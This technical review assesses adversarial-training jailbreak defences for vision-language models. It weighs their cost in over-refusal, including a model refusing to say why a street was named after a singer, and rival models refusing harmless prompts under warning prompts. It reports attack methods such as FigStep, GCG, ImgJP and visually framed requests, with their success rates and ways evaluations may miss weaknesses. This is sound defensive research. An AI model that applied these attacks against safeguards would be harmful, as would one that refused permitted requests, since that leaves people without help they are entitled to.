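Theory gives a reason to expect some loss of accuracy in image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied a toy task much like Tramèr and Boneh's, again with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature averages $\eta y$, and the attacker can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$.

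With the same 100 weak features as in the earlier example ($\eta = 0.2$) and $p = 0.9$, the sign of their sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong feature. Under attack, the sum's accuracy falls to 2.3%, while the strong feature's stays at 90%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its accuracy on clean inputs is at least $1-\delta$, then

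$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.9$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 9% accurate under attack.

The proof compares two kinds of input. In the first, the label and the strong feature are both $+1$, but an attacker has made the weak features point to $-1$. In the second, there is no attack and the label is $-1$, but the strong feature is wrongly $+1$. The two have exactly the same statistics, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong.

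Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a training method called TRADES. They split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that an attack can flip. TRADES penalises each separately:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

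The KL divergence measures how much the attack changes the model's output, and $\beta$ sets its weight relative to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from about 89% to 85% and raised accuracy under attack from about 49% to 57%.

### How much of this applies to refusals

The theorem applies only when attacked inputs of one class look just like clean inputs of another. Image noise doesn't cause this when the harmful request is in the text, because the noise leaves the words intact. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that robustness will make the model less useful in this case.

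Robustness and usefulness conflict again when harmless and harmful inputs overlap. For example, a tenant and a burglar could both send a photograph of a locked door and ask how to get past it. The two also conflict when the answer depends on the picture, because noise can make one picture's features resemble another's. This is consistent with the results of Malik and colleagues, whose robust model lost a few points on clean pictures after adversarial tuning.

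TRADES's second term doesn't carry over directly either. It rewards the model for giving the same answer with and without an attack. This is sensible for harmless questions, and FARE applies a similar idea to visual features, but for a harmful request it helps only if the model already refuses without an attack. In Qi and colleagues' tests, MiniGPT-4 complied with about half of the requests for violence and crime when shown an unmodified picture, and rewarding consistency would preserve that behaviour. SafeMLLM and E2AT instead train the model to refuse, and they protect usefulness with separate, unattacked examples.

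In practice, an update that makes a model more likely to refuse under attack can also make it more likely to refuse harmless inputs, as in the two-pixel example. This problem comes from the training procedure, and a better choice of harmless training examples can reduce it.

### SafeMLLM without its harmless examples

Yin and colleagues measured this effect by removing the utility loss, which trains SafeMLLM on harmless pictures and questions. They asked each 13B model 100 questions about pictures, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.

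| 13B model | SafeMLLM | Without the utility loss |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.81 | 2.10 |
| InstructBLIP | 7.34 | 1.97 |
| LLaVA | 7.45 | 7.29 |

The low scores come largely from refusals. For example, GPT-4 Turbo gave a 1 to an answer in which the model refused to suggest why a street might be named after the singer Mel Tormé, on the grounds that it is unethical to name streets after people who had done harm.

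A rough calculation shows how common such refusals must have been. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the answers are refusals with a grade of 1, and the rest keep the usual average $s$. The mean grade is then $m = (1-\rho)s + \rho$, so

$$\rho = \frac{s-m}{s-1}$$

This gives a refusal rate of about 81% for MiniGPT-4, 85% for InstructBLIP and 2% for LLaVA.

LLaVA seems to barely need the utility loss term, but the test probably makes it look better than it is. The test questions come from LLaVA-Instruct-80K, a dataset made for training LLaVA. Yin and colleagues kept these questions out of adversarial training, but LLaVA may well have been trained on them earlier.

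The result was very different on MM-Vet, a harder benchmark. Removing the utility loss lowered LLaVA's score from 37.8 to 21.6 and MiniGPT-4's from 22.8 to 7.2, according to PaperNotes' summary of the conference version by Yin and colleagues. If refusals score zero and account for the whole drop, LLaVA refused about 43% of the questions. So LLaVA needs harmless examples too, which could not be seen from the test of 100 familiar questions.

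### What MM-Vet shows about the full method

MM-Vet has 217 questions about pictures, and GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers. Each model gets an overall score and separate scores for skills such as recognising objects, reading text and writing fluent answers. The table compares the original models with the same models after SafeMLLM training, which includes the utility loss.

| Model | Overall: original | SafeMLLM | Reading text: original | SafeMLLM | Writing: original | SafeMLLM |
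|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 32.2 | 32.5 | 24.0 | 24.1 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| LLaVA-13B | 36.0 | 37.8 | 25.9 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 29.8 | 29.1 | 22.6 | 13.5 | 17.6 | 26.3 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 27.8 | 31.3 | 17.3 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 26.1 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 21.8 | 22.2 | 15.1 | 15.9 | 20.1 | 16.6 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 20.8 | 22.8 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.9 |

Overall scores rose on five of the six models, and the average went from 28.1 to 29.3. Yin and colleagues conclude that SafeMLLM barely affects the models' general abilities. For the two LLaVA models, the scores for individual skills support this.

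Total scores for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 held steady or rose, but some individual scores fell. InstructBLIP-7B's score for reading text dropped by 40% and MiniGPT-4-13B's by about a third. Their writing scores rose enough during the same training to offset these losses, probably because the 500 harmless examples come from LLaVA's data, which contains long, fluent answers. InstructBLIP-13B's writing score more than doubled, and adversarial training is unlikely to have caused that.

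A fairer baseline would be the original model after training on the same 500 examples with no attacks. If that model scored 33 where SafeMLLM scores 31.3, the adversarial part of the training would have lowered the score, and we couldn't see this from the present comparison. R2D2 and CAT, which train only the language model and use no images, averaged 25.4 and 27.1. Part of SafeMLLM's lead over them may also come from the harmless examples.

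Some of SafeMLLM's resistance to FigStep on InstructBLIP-7B and MiniGPT-4-13B could come from those models' loss of reading ability. But FigStep also never succeeded against the two LLaVA models, which read as well as before, so SafeMLLM can block the attack without impairing reading.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Each of the 217 questions is worth about half a point, so InstructBLIP-7B's overall loss of 0.7 points is equivalent to less than two questions. Its maths score fell from 11.5 to 3.8, but this is probably a difference of only two questions, because the maths scores tend to move in steps of 3.8.

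### E2AT's claim of almost no loss

Lu and colleagues say in the E2AT abstract that their method maintains clean-task performance. They base this on LLaVA-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions about pictures. Their table reports the scores as percent accuracy, although such questions have no single right answer and a language model usually grades the responses.

| Defence | LLaVA | Bunny | mPLUG-Owl2 |
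|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 55.4 | 65.0 |
| Hardened vision encoder | 50.8 | 50.1 | 58.4 |
| PAT (safety prefix) | 60.7 | 55.2 | 67.0 |
| BlueSuffix | 49.1 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| E2AT | 57.7 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

With E2AT, LLaVA gains 3.2 points, Bunny loses 0.7 and mPLUG-Owl2 loses 3.5. On average, the three models lose only 0.3 points, which fits the claim.

But PAT's results give reason to doubt that these scores measure ability very precisely. PAT adds a prefix and changes no weights, yet LLaVA's score rises by 6.2 points. The prefix is very unlikely to have improved LLaVA's understanding of images. It may have led LLaVA to answer in a style that scores well, or the score may vary by several points between runs. Either way, E2AT's gain on LLaVA and its loss on mPLUG-Owl2 are weak evidence that it changed either model's ability.

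Bunny's result has a further problem, because its score of 54.7 and its mean attack success rate of 0.002 never occur together in the results by training length:

| Bunny | Mean attack success rate | LLaVA-Bench score | Change from undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.266 | 55.4 | |
| After one epoch | 0.056 | 54.7 | −0.7 |
| After two epochs | 0.002 | 52.7 | −2.7 |
| After three epochs | 0.002 | 51.3 | −4.1 |

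The two headline figures appear to come from different checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. A developer can choose a checkpoint that loses almost no usefulness but still lets some attacks succeed, or one that stops almost all attacks but scores about three points lower. Both are better than BlueSuffix, which leaves an attack success rate of 0.132 and lowers the score by five points. The third epoch of training doesn't seem worthwhile, since it lowers the score again without improving robustness.

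Losing usefulness doesn't guarantee robustness, though. When Lu and colleagues trained Bunny on text suffixes alone, its score fell to 49.6 and its mean attack success rate stayed at 0.27.

### The wording of the refusal

The choice of refusal text affected LLaVA more than most other settings did. Lu and colleagues trained one version to answer every attack with a fixed sentence beginning "I'm sorry, but I can't", and another with varied refusals from GPT-4. The fixed-sentence version scored 50.5 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 57.7 for the varied-refusal version and 54.5 for the undefended model.

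Lu and colleagues found that the model trained on the fixed sentence often answered legitimate questions with it, probably because a model can learn to produce one opening almost regardless of the request. A refusal that explains what is wrong with a particular request depends more on that request's content. Training on such refusals also spreads the probability over many openings, so no single phrase becomes the default answer.

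The fixed sentence gave better protection, with a mean attack success rate of 0.008, compared with 0.054 for varied refusals. Most of the difference comes from FigStep, which succeeded at a rate of 0.18 against the model with varied refusals and never against the model with the fixed sentence. The paper's text attributes the 0.18 to the fixed sentence, but its results table attributes it to varied refusals. This looks like a trade-off caused by over-refusal, since a model that refuses too readily will also refuse more attacks.

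### Over-refusal that appears when defences are combined

Shi and colleagues measured over-refusal directly when they tested CEMMA on Qwen3-VL-8B. They also tried adding AdaShield, a defence by Wang, Liu and colleagues that puts a warning prompt before the input. The percentages move in steps of 2.5, which suggests there were about 40 harmless test prompts. The last column uses that estimate to give the likely number of refusals.

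| Training | Warning prompt | Success rate of unseen attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Likely count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 20.9% | 2.5% | 1 of 40 |
| None | Yes | 2.5% | 20.0% | 8 of 40 |
| Fixed fine-tuning | No | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0 of 40 |
| Fixed fine-tuning | Yes | 1.3% | 40.0% | 16 of 40 |
| CEMMA | No | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0 of 40 |
| CEMMA | Yes | 1.3% | 7.5% | 3 of 40 |

Neither trained model refused any harmless requests without the prompt. With it, the model with fixed fine-tuning refused 40% of them (16 of 40) and the CEMMA model refused 7.5% (3 of 40). A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few requests.

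A model that never refuses harmless questions can still be close to refusing them. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score rises above 0. If harmless questions score around −3 in one model and −1 in another, both models answer them. If a warning prompt then adds 2 to every score, the first model still answers, but the second refuses constantly. Fixed fine-tuning may have left Qwen3-VL like the second model, although Shi and colleagues don't test this explanation.

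For CEMMA, adding the prompt also brought little benefit. The attack success rate fell from 2.5% to 1.3%, probably one fewer success out of about 80, while the model refused three harmless prompts. In *SURE*, Gou, Dong and colleagues found a similar drawback with a different prompt that asks the model to reason about safety. It helped somewhat against jailbreaks but significantly raised the refusal rate, because the model still couldn't tell specific situations apart.

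CEMMA's own score of zero comes from a favourable test, because the harmless test prompts and the harmless conversations in its training data both come from VLGuard. The result shows that the model still answers familiar kinds of question, but it might do worse on other kinds of harmless question.

### Defences that need no adversarial training

BlueSuffix doesn't change the model's weights, but it still lowers LLaVA-Bench scores by 5.0 to 5.4 points for all three models, probably because cleaning the image and text removes some of what an honest user sent. Lu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to clean the text to save computation, and a stronger model might have preserved more.

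*Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces each of the 576 vectors that represent a picture with the nearest entry in a learned list of 16,000, much as a tokenizer maps text to a fixed vocabulary. Small changes to a picture then often have no effect, because the nearest entry stays the same. A separate vector for the whole picture maps to one of 128 entries. If more than 60% of the example pictures assigned to one of these entries belong to a single harmful category, the model rejects every picture that maps to it.

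Across four kinds of jailbreak, attacks on Q-MLLM-7B succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 50.5% for LLaVA-1.5. The ordinary tasks gave mixed results:

| Model | ScienceQA (accuracy) | POPE (average F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 61.2 | 83.3 |
| Q-MLLM-7B | 66.2 | 78.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 55.4 | 72.2 |
| InstructBLIP-7B with Q-MLLM's method | 55.5 | 71.8 |

ScienceQA's multiple-choice questions depend heavily on knowledge, while POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. Rounding the image vectors may remove detail, which would explain the fall on POPE. The rise on ScienceQA may come from a different language model, since Zhao and colleagues built Q-MLLM-7B on Llama 2 and LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna. On InstructBLIP, the method changed both scores very little.

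Q-MLLM wrongly rejected 3.6% of neutral pictures. That figure leaves out refusals of pictures classed as harmful, which include pictures of alcohol, cigarettes and knives, even though the test request is only to describe the picture. Q-MLLM rejected 76.2% of the alcohol pictures. Rejecting a photograph of a wine bottle counts as a successful defence, but a user who wants help reading the label would call it over-refusal.

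Null-space steering tries to avoid the cost by construction. It adds a correction $\Delta h$ to an internal activation $h$ while the model answers, and chooses the matrix $\Delta$ so that

$$\Delta h_j = 0 \quad \text{for activations } h_j \text{ recorded on harmless requests}$$

For harmful requests, the correction points towards refusal. Because $\Delta$ is linear, it leaves every linear combination of the recorded activations unchanged. But a harmless question about a kitchen knife might produce an activation that is not such a combination, and the correction could then push the model towards refusing it. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how varied the recorded requests are. Adversarial training depends on the variety of its harmless examples in the same way.

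### Who pays for the computation

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into searching for attacks. With $M$ attack steps per weight update, each batch of harmful requests needs about $M+1$ forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary fine-tuning. SafeMLLM uses 40 steps, so the search accounts for about 98% of the passes on harmful requests. This is still practical at the scale of these experiments, where a complete run takes about four hours on one GPU.

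The developer does this training once for each version of the model, and answering a request afterwards takes no more computation than before. BlueSuffix doesn't require retraining the model, but it has to clean the input on every request. Its text cleaner in Lu and colleagues' tests is about as large as LLaVA-7B itself, so for a widely used model, the cleaning would soon take more computation than a few hours of training. Q-MLLM requires much more training, because it repeats LLaVA's training on about 558,000 captioned pictures and 665,000 conversations. A warning prompt takes almost no computation, but on Qwen3-VL it caused more over-refusal than either kind of training did alone.

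### What small tests can miss

Most requests to a deployed model are harmless, so even a low rate of over-refusal affects many people. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that refuses 2% of harmless requests will refuse about 20 of them for every harmful request it receives.

A test with 40 prompts is too small to reliably detect a low refusal rate. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of seeing no refusals is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%. CEMMA's result of zero refusals in 40 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a test would need about 300 prompts with no refusals.

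Average grades don't reveal rare refusals any better. By the earlier formula, a SafeMLLM model's grade would fall by only about 0.13 if it refused 2 of 100 questions, a drop that is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. Graders can also reward style, as InstructBLIP's writing scores suggest. Counting refusals separately from the quality of the remaining answers would make the refusals visible, and scoring factual questions against known answers would reduce the influence of style.

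LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet may miss over-refusal because they consist mostly of ordinary questions that sensible safety training should not affect. Over-refusal is more likely for harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to sharpen the knife in a photograph or what the warning label on a bottle of bleach says. VLGuard's training data pairs the same harmless picture with a safe and an unsafe instruction. A test on several hundred such pairs, with and without a warning prompt, would show whether a model distinguishes the two requests or just refuses more often.

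## How far the measured robustness can be trusted

A low attack success rate can mean that a model resists attacks, or that the attacks in the test were weak. Let $\ell_\theta(z)$ be 1 if a model with weights $\theta$ gives a harmful answer to the input $z$, and 0 if it doesn't. However an attacker picks $z$ from the set $S$ of allowed inputs,

$$\ell_\theta(z) \;\le\; \max_{z' \in S} \ell_\theta(z')$$

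Apart from sampling and judging errors, the measured attack success rate is a lower limit on the rate the best possible attacker would achieve. The gap between the two depends on how the tester chose the inputs.

### Fixed, rerun and adaptive tests

A *fixed test set* contains inputs made before the defended model existed, or for a different model. In a *rerun attack*, the tester runs an existing attack algorithm again on the defended model, so it can search for weaknesses specific to that model. In an *adaptive attack*, the tester also studies the defence and redesigns the algorithm to get around it. Malik and colleagues did this against a defence that adds random noise at test time, by optimising the attack over many samples of the noise.

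| Defence | Fixed inputs | Attacks run on the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMLLM | FigStep, MM-SafetyBench | ImgJP, VAA, GCG, AutoDAN |
| E2AT | JailBreakV-28K, MM-SafetyBench | BAP, GCG, AutoDAN |
| Adversary-Aware DPO | A set of existing jailbreaks | A noisy image for each request |
| VLGuard | FigStep, unsafe image-instruction pairs | VAA |
| CEMMA | Six sets of existing attacks | None |

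VLGuard's results show how much the type of test matters. Weng and colleagues optimised ImgJP pictures on MiniGPT models and then tested them on a VLGuard-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Yin and colleagues optimised new pictures on the VLGuard-trained model itself.

| Attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Transferred pictures: undefended | VLGuard | Rerun attack: undefended | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 57.0% | 0% | 75.0% | 88.0% |
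| VAA (any picture allowed) | 48.5% | 0% | 42.5% | 10.0% |

The two teams used different requests, judges and copies of the VLGuard-trained model, but these differences are unlikely to explain an 88-point gap. The transferred pictures were also a poor test. Undefended LLaVA gave harmful answers to 59% of the same requests when they were paired with a blank image, so the ImgJP pictures added nothing. The VLGuard-trained model therefore only had to refuse plain requests to do well on this test.

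### E2AT's adaptive test

E2AT's main results come from JailBreakV-28K, which uses the same prompts for every model and so can't exploit weaknesses specific to E2AT. Lu and colleagues state a black-box threat model, but they also tested E2AT against an attacker who fully understands the defence, making 100 attempts on LLaVA with each of three attacks. One of these, BAP, changes the image and the prompt together, and it is the only one of the three missing from the earlier comparisons.

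| Attack | Original LLaVA | After E2AT |
|---|---|---|
| BAP | 68% | 2% |
| GCG | 98% | 8% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 8% |

These large reductions are better evidence than the fixed benchmark. But Lu and colleagues don't explain how the attacker adapted to the defence or how many steps each attack had, so the test as described is closer to a rerun than to an adaptive attack.

Lu and colleagues also don't specify which requests they used to test E2AT against GCG and AutoDAN. Researchers usually test these attacks on AdvBench, and E2AT trained on all 520 AdvBench requests. If Lu and colleagues used AdvBench too, the model had already learned to refuse the test requests. SafeMLLM avoids this problem because its 100 training questions come from a different collection.

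E2AT's 8% attack success rate under GCG is not directly comparable with SafeMLLM's 0%, because GCG succeeded against undefended LLaVA-7B 98% of the time in Lu and colleagues' test and only 62% in Yin and colleagues'. Either Lu and colleagues ran a stronger version of the attack or their judge counted more responses as successful attacks, and either would make E2AT look worse by comparison.

### Blocking the search instead of the attack

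An optimised attack can fail either because no harmful input exists or because the search doesn't find one. Adversarial training can make the search fail even when harmful inputs still exist.

Measured robustness can be misleading when a defense targets the same objective as the attacks used to test it. SafeMLLM makes compliant openings improbable, and GCG and ImgJP search for inputs that produce those openings. Suppose an attacked model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.30 after such an opening and 0.05 after any other. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 but doesn't change the second, the attack will seem to have almost no effect. The model will still give a harmful answer one time in twenty, and an attack aimed at other openings might raise that rate.

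Training can also make the loss nearly flat or very jagged around ordinary inputs, so that following the gradient in small steps no longer leads towards a successful attack. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. Several checks can reveal it, and some of them can be done using the published tests.

**Longer attacks.** Yin and colleagues tested SafeMLLM using each attack's published settings: 100 steps for ImgJP, 5,000 for VAA, 500 for GCG's 32-token suffix and 100 rounds per request for AutoDAN. Those settings were adequate for undefended models, but a defended model may need a longer search. ImgJP ran for only two and a half times as many steps as the attack used in SafeMLLM's training. Schlarmann and colleagues' attack on LLaVA was much weaker with 500 steps than with 10,000. Measuring ImgJP's success rate after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps would show whether it levels off.

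**Restarts.** ImgJP, VAA and GCG each produce one image or suffix per model, which the tester then tries on every request. Yin and colleagues mention no restarts, so GCG's 600 failures against SafeMLLM seem to come from only six searches, one per model. If each search had a 39% chance of finding a suffix that works, all six would fail about 5% of the time, since $0.61^6 \approx 0.05$. An attacker who ran ten searches would almost certainly succeed at least once. Six failed searches are therefore weak evidence that an attacker who keeps searching would also fail, though this calculation assumes that all six models are equally hard to attack.

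**Direct optimisation.** The ImgJP and GCG tests optimise an attack on 25 requests and measure its success on 100 others. A failure could mean that the search never worked on the 25, or that it worked but didn't carry over to the other 100. The success rate on the 25 would distinguish the two. An attacker who wants one particular answer can also optimise for that request alone, as in the tests of Adversary-Aware DPO.

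SafeMLLM does well against attacks with other objectives and methods. VAA targets derogatory sentences instead of a compliant opening, and it succeeded once in 240 attempts. AutoDAN uses no gradients, so gradient masking wouldn't stop it, and it succeeded once in 600 attempts. But AutoDAN still scores its prompts by the probability of a compliant opening, so it could miss harmful answers that begin differently.

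Someone with full access to a model can do anything that someone without it can, so a good white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a black-box one. But in E2AT's results, FigStep, which needs no optimisation and no access to the model's internals, succeeded 18% of the time in the main LLaVA comparison, while the three attacks in the adaptive test succeeded 2% to 8% of the time. The requests may have differed, and FigStep's rate is inconsistent across Lu and colleagues' tables. Still, the optimised attacks probably missed the model's weakest point.

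A control with a harmless target would also help. Schlarmann and colleagues could make LLaVA output a chosen sentence in every attempt. If the same attack can make a SafeMLLM-trained model repeat a harmless sentence but not begin a harmful answer, the attack works and the model's refusals are probably robust. If it can do neither, the attack may not work on this model even for harmless targets, and its failure to produce harmful answers would be weak evidence of robustness.

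### What zero successes can show

Even a perfect attack leaves statistical uncertainty, as CEMMA's small test of over-refusal did. After $n$ independent attempts with no successes, the highest true rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Test on one model | Attempts | Highest rate compatible with zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100 | 3.0% |
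| FigStep | 50 | 5.8% |
| VAA | 40 | 7.2% |

These limits reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. They treat the picture or suffix as fixed, so they don't account for the possibility that another search would have found a more effective one.

Some differences between defences are also too small to interpret. On LLaVA-7B, ImgJP succeeded 6 times in 100 against SafeMLLM and 9 times against CAT. The 95% confidence intervals, about 2% to 13% and 4% to 16%, overlap too much to show which defence is better. The AutoDAN results clearly favour SafeMLLM, with 1 success against it and 27 against CAT. For E2AT, 8 successful attacks in 100 are compatible with a true success rate of about 4% to 15%.

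A low success rate per attempt can still be a problem if an attacker can retry. At 3% per attempt, 23 independent attempts would give an even chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model refuses some requests every time. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of retrying on current models, using requests whose harmful meaning comes partly from a picture. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, one kind of request succeeded 15.1% of the time with one attempt and 40.9% with five. Five independent attempts would have given 56%, so some requests consistently failed, but retrying still nearly tripled the success rate.

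### Different judges

FigStep's success rate on undefended LLaVA-7B ranges from 36% to 90% across these papers:

| Tested by | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | A model based on LLaVA | 36% |
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 40% |
| Weng and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 50.5% |
| Weng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 84% |
| Zong and colleagues | Absence of stock refusal phrases | 90.4% |

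The requests and prompts differ between teams, but Weng and colleagues' two middle rates are for the same answers. Their GPT-4 judge saw only the model's answer, and Weng and colleagues suggest that it counted any description of harmful content as unsafe. The HarmBench classifier was more likely to require an answer to the harmful request. Yin and colleagues' stricter judge saw both the request and the answer, and had instructions to ignore disclaimers.

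Judging errors matter more when few attacks succeed. If a judge detects a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, a true success rate of $t$ produces a measured rate of

$$m = s\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

E2AT's 8% could reflect a true rate of 5.7% if the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but flags 3% of safe ones, or 12% if it never flags a safe answer but misses a third of harmful ones. SafeMLLM's many zeros suggest that its judge rarely flags refusals, but we can't tell from them how many harmful answers it misses.

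Using several judges makes the results depend less on any one of them. Azulay and colleagues used three language models, which all agreed on 84.3% of 3,975 answers. Only 24 of the 624 disagreements were between a refusal and full compliance. Most involved incomplete or off-topic answers, which a damaged model is also likely to produce. Yin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues could apply the same method to their saved answers without running new attacks.

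### Old models and unclear pictures

An attack can also fail because the model doesn't understand it. Weng and colleagues found that InstructBLIP often just repeated the words in a FigStep image, while MiniGPT-4 apologised for being unable to generate images. Both had low attack success rates for reasons unrelated to safety.

Test pictures can be unclear too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dressed in Authority*, regenerated MM-SafetyBench's pictures with a better image generator and had GPT-4.1 check whether they expressed the intended harmful meaning. About 70% were still ambiguous. The original benchmark adds key words to its pictures, which should make them clearer, but some attacks counted as successfully defended may still have failed because the pictures were confusing.

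This matters for SafeMLLM and E2AT because the models they protect date from 2023 and early 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. Newer models read images better, so they can follow harmful instructions that LLaVA-1.5 would have misunderstood. They also refuse more often without any special defence. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) sent plain AdvBench requests to six open models. LLaVA-1.6 answered 21% of them, and the other five answered between 0% and 4.4%. Adversarial training therefore has less room to improve such models on plain requests, and its value would depend on harder attacks.

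### Attacks unlike those in training

Adversarial training protects most directly against attacks similar to those used in training. Work from 2026 covers two kinds of attack that differ from the ones SafeMLLM and E2AT train on.

The first is adversarial pictures that transfer between models. Cui and colleagues optimised one picture on a 7B open model and tested it on five other small open models. On AdvBench requests, the average success rate rose from 6.0% without an attack to 52.2%. Two older image attacks averaged 5.6% and 5.2%, no higher than without an attack. Some of the increase came from the text that accompanied the new picture. On four of the five models, that text succeeded 25.5% of the time alone and 57.6% with the picture.

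The same picture had little effect on much larger models. The success rate rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test set of about 50 requests, so the change on GPT-5 was probably a single request. Cui and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to these models being larger than the one they optimised on, but they lacked the computing power to test this with a larger one.

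In the second kind, visually framed requests, the harmful meaning comes from the picture or from combining parts that each look harmless. Azulay and colleagues tested four versions on six current models. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four versions, in percent, with up to five attempts per request.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2 | 14.4 |
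| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 29.6 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.4 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.8 | 97.5 |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to harmful intent in pictures. Their clearest example is Claude Haiku 4.5, where the visual attack had the highest success rate in the table, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text attack. But the text attack succeeded more often in 12 of the 23 comparisons they report, so part of the weakness seems to be in how models handle indirect requests of any kind. They also found that many attacks failed because the model misunderstood them, and warn that these attacks may become more effective as models improve.

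Liu, Xu and colleagues, who work with natural photographs and related harmful questions, likewise report consistently high success rates against strong models.

Neither Cui and colleagues nor Azulay and colleagues tested a model trained with SafeMLLM or E2AT. Of the models in their tests, GPT-5.2 may be the closest to an adversarially trained one, since OpenAI trained it on attacks from an early version of GPT-Red. But those attacks were mainly prompt injections, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this training from that of OpenAI's other safety work.

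It is hard to predict how SafeMLLM or E2AT would do against visually framed requests. FigStep never succeeded against SafeMLLM in the preprint's tests, so some of its protection extends to requests inside pictures. A visually framed request is harder to recognise, because the model has to work out the meaning before it can refuse. A test would need a newer model than LLaVA-1.5, and harmless requests framed in the same way to check that the model understands the format.

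### A third input

Researchers have also applied adversarial training to language models that take speech. They altered recordings of harmful requests to make the models comply, then trained the models to refuse the altered recordings. Under the strongest white-box attack, this improved safety over ordinary safety fine-tuning by 45% to 300% in relative terms, depending on the language model.

Relative figures don't show how safe the models were. If the measure is the share of safe answers, a 300% improvement means four times as many, so in that case at most 25% of answers were safe after ordinary fine-tuning. The result still suggests that the basic method works for another continuous input, and it is consistent with VLGuard's weakness against rerun attacks. It doesn't show that training on pictures and text would protect a model that also accepts speech. Yin and colleagues say that SafeMLLM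 may be ineffective against attacks through audio or video.

### No independent replications

No independent team appears to have published a replication of SafeMLLM or E2AT. Each defence's designers also chose the attacks, budgets and judge used to test it. Outside testing made a large difference for VLGuard, because Yin and colleagues found a weakness to ImgJP that Zong and colleagues' own white-box test with VAA had not revealed.

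Yin and colleagues said in their preprint that they would release their code and trained models. With the trained weights, another team could run longer searches and attacks designed for SafeMLLM without repeating the training.
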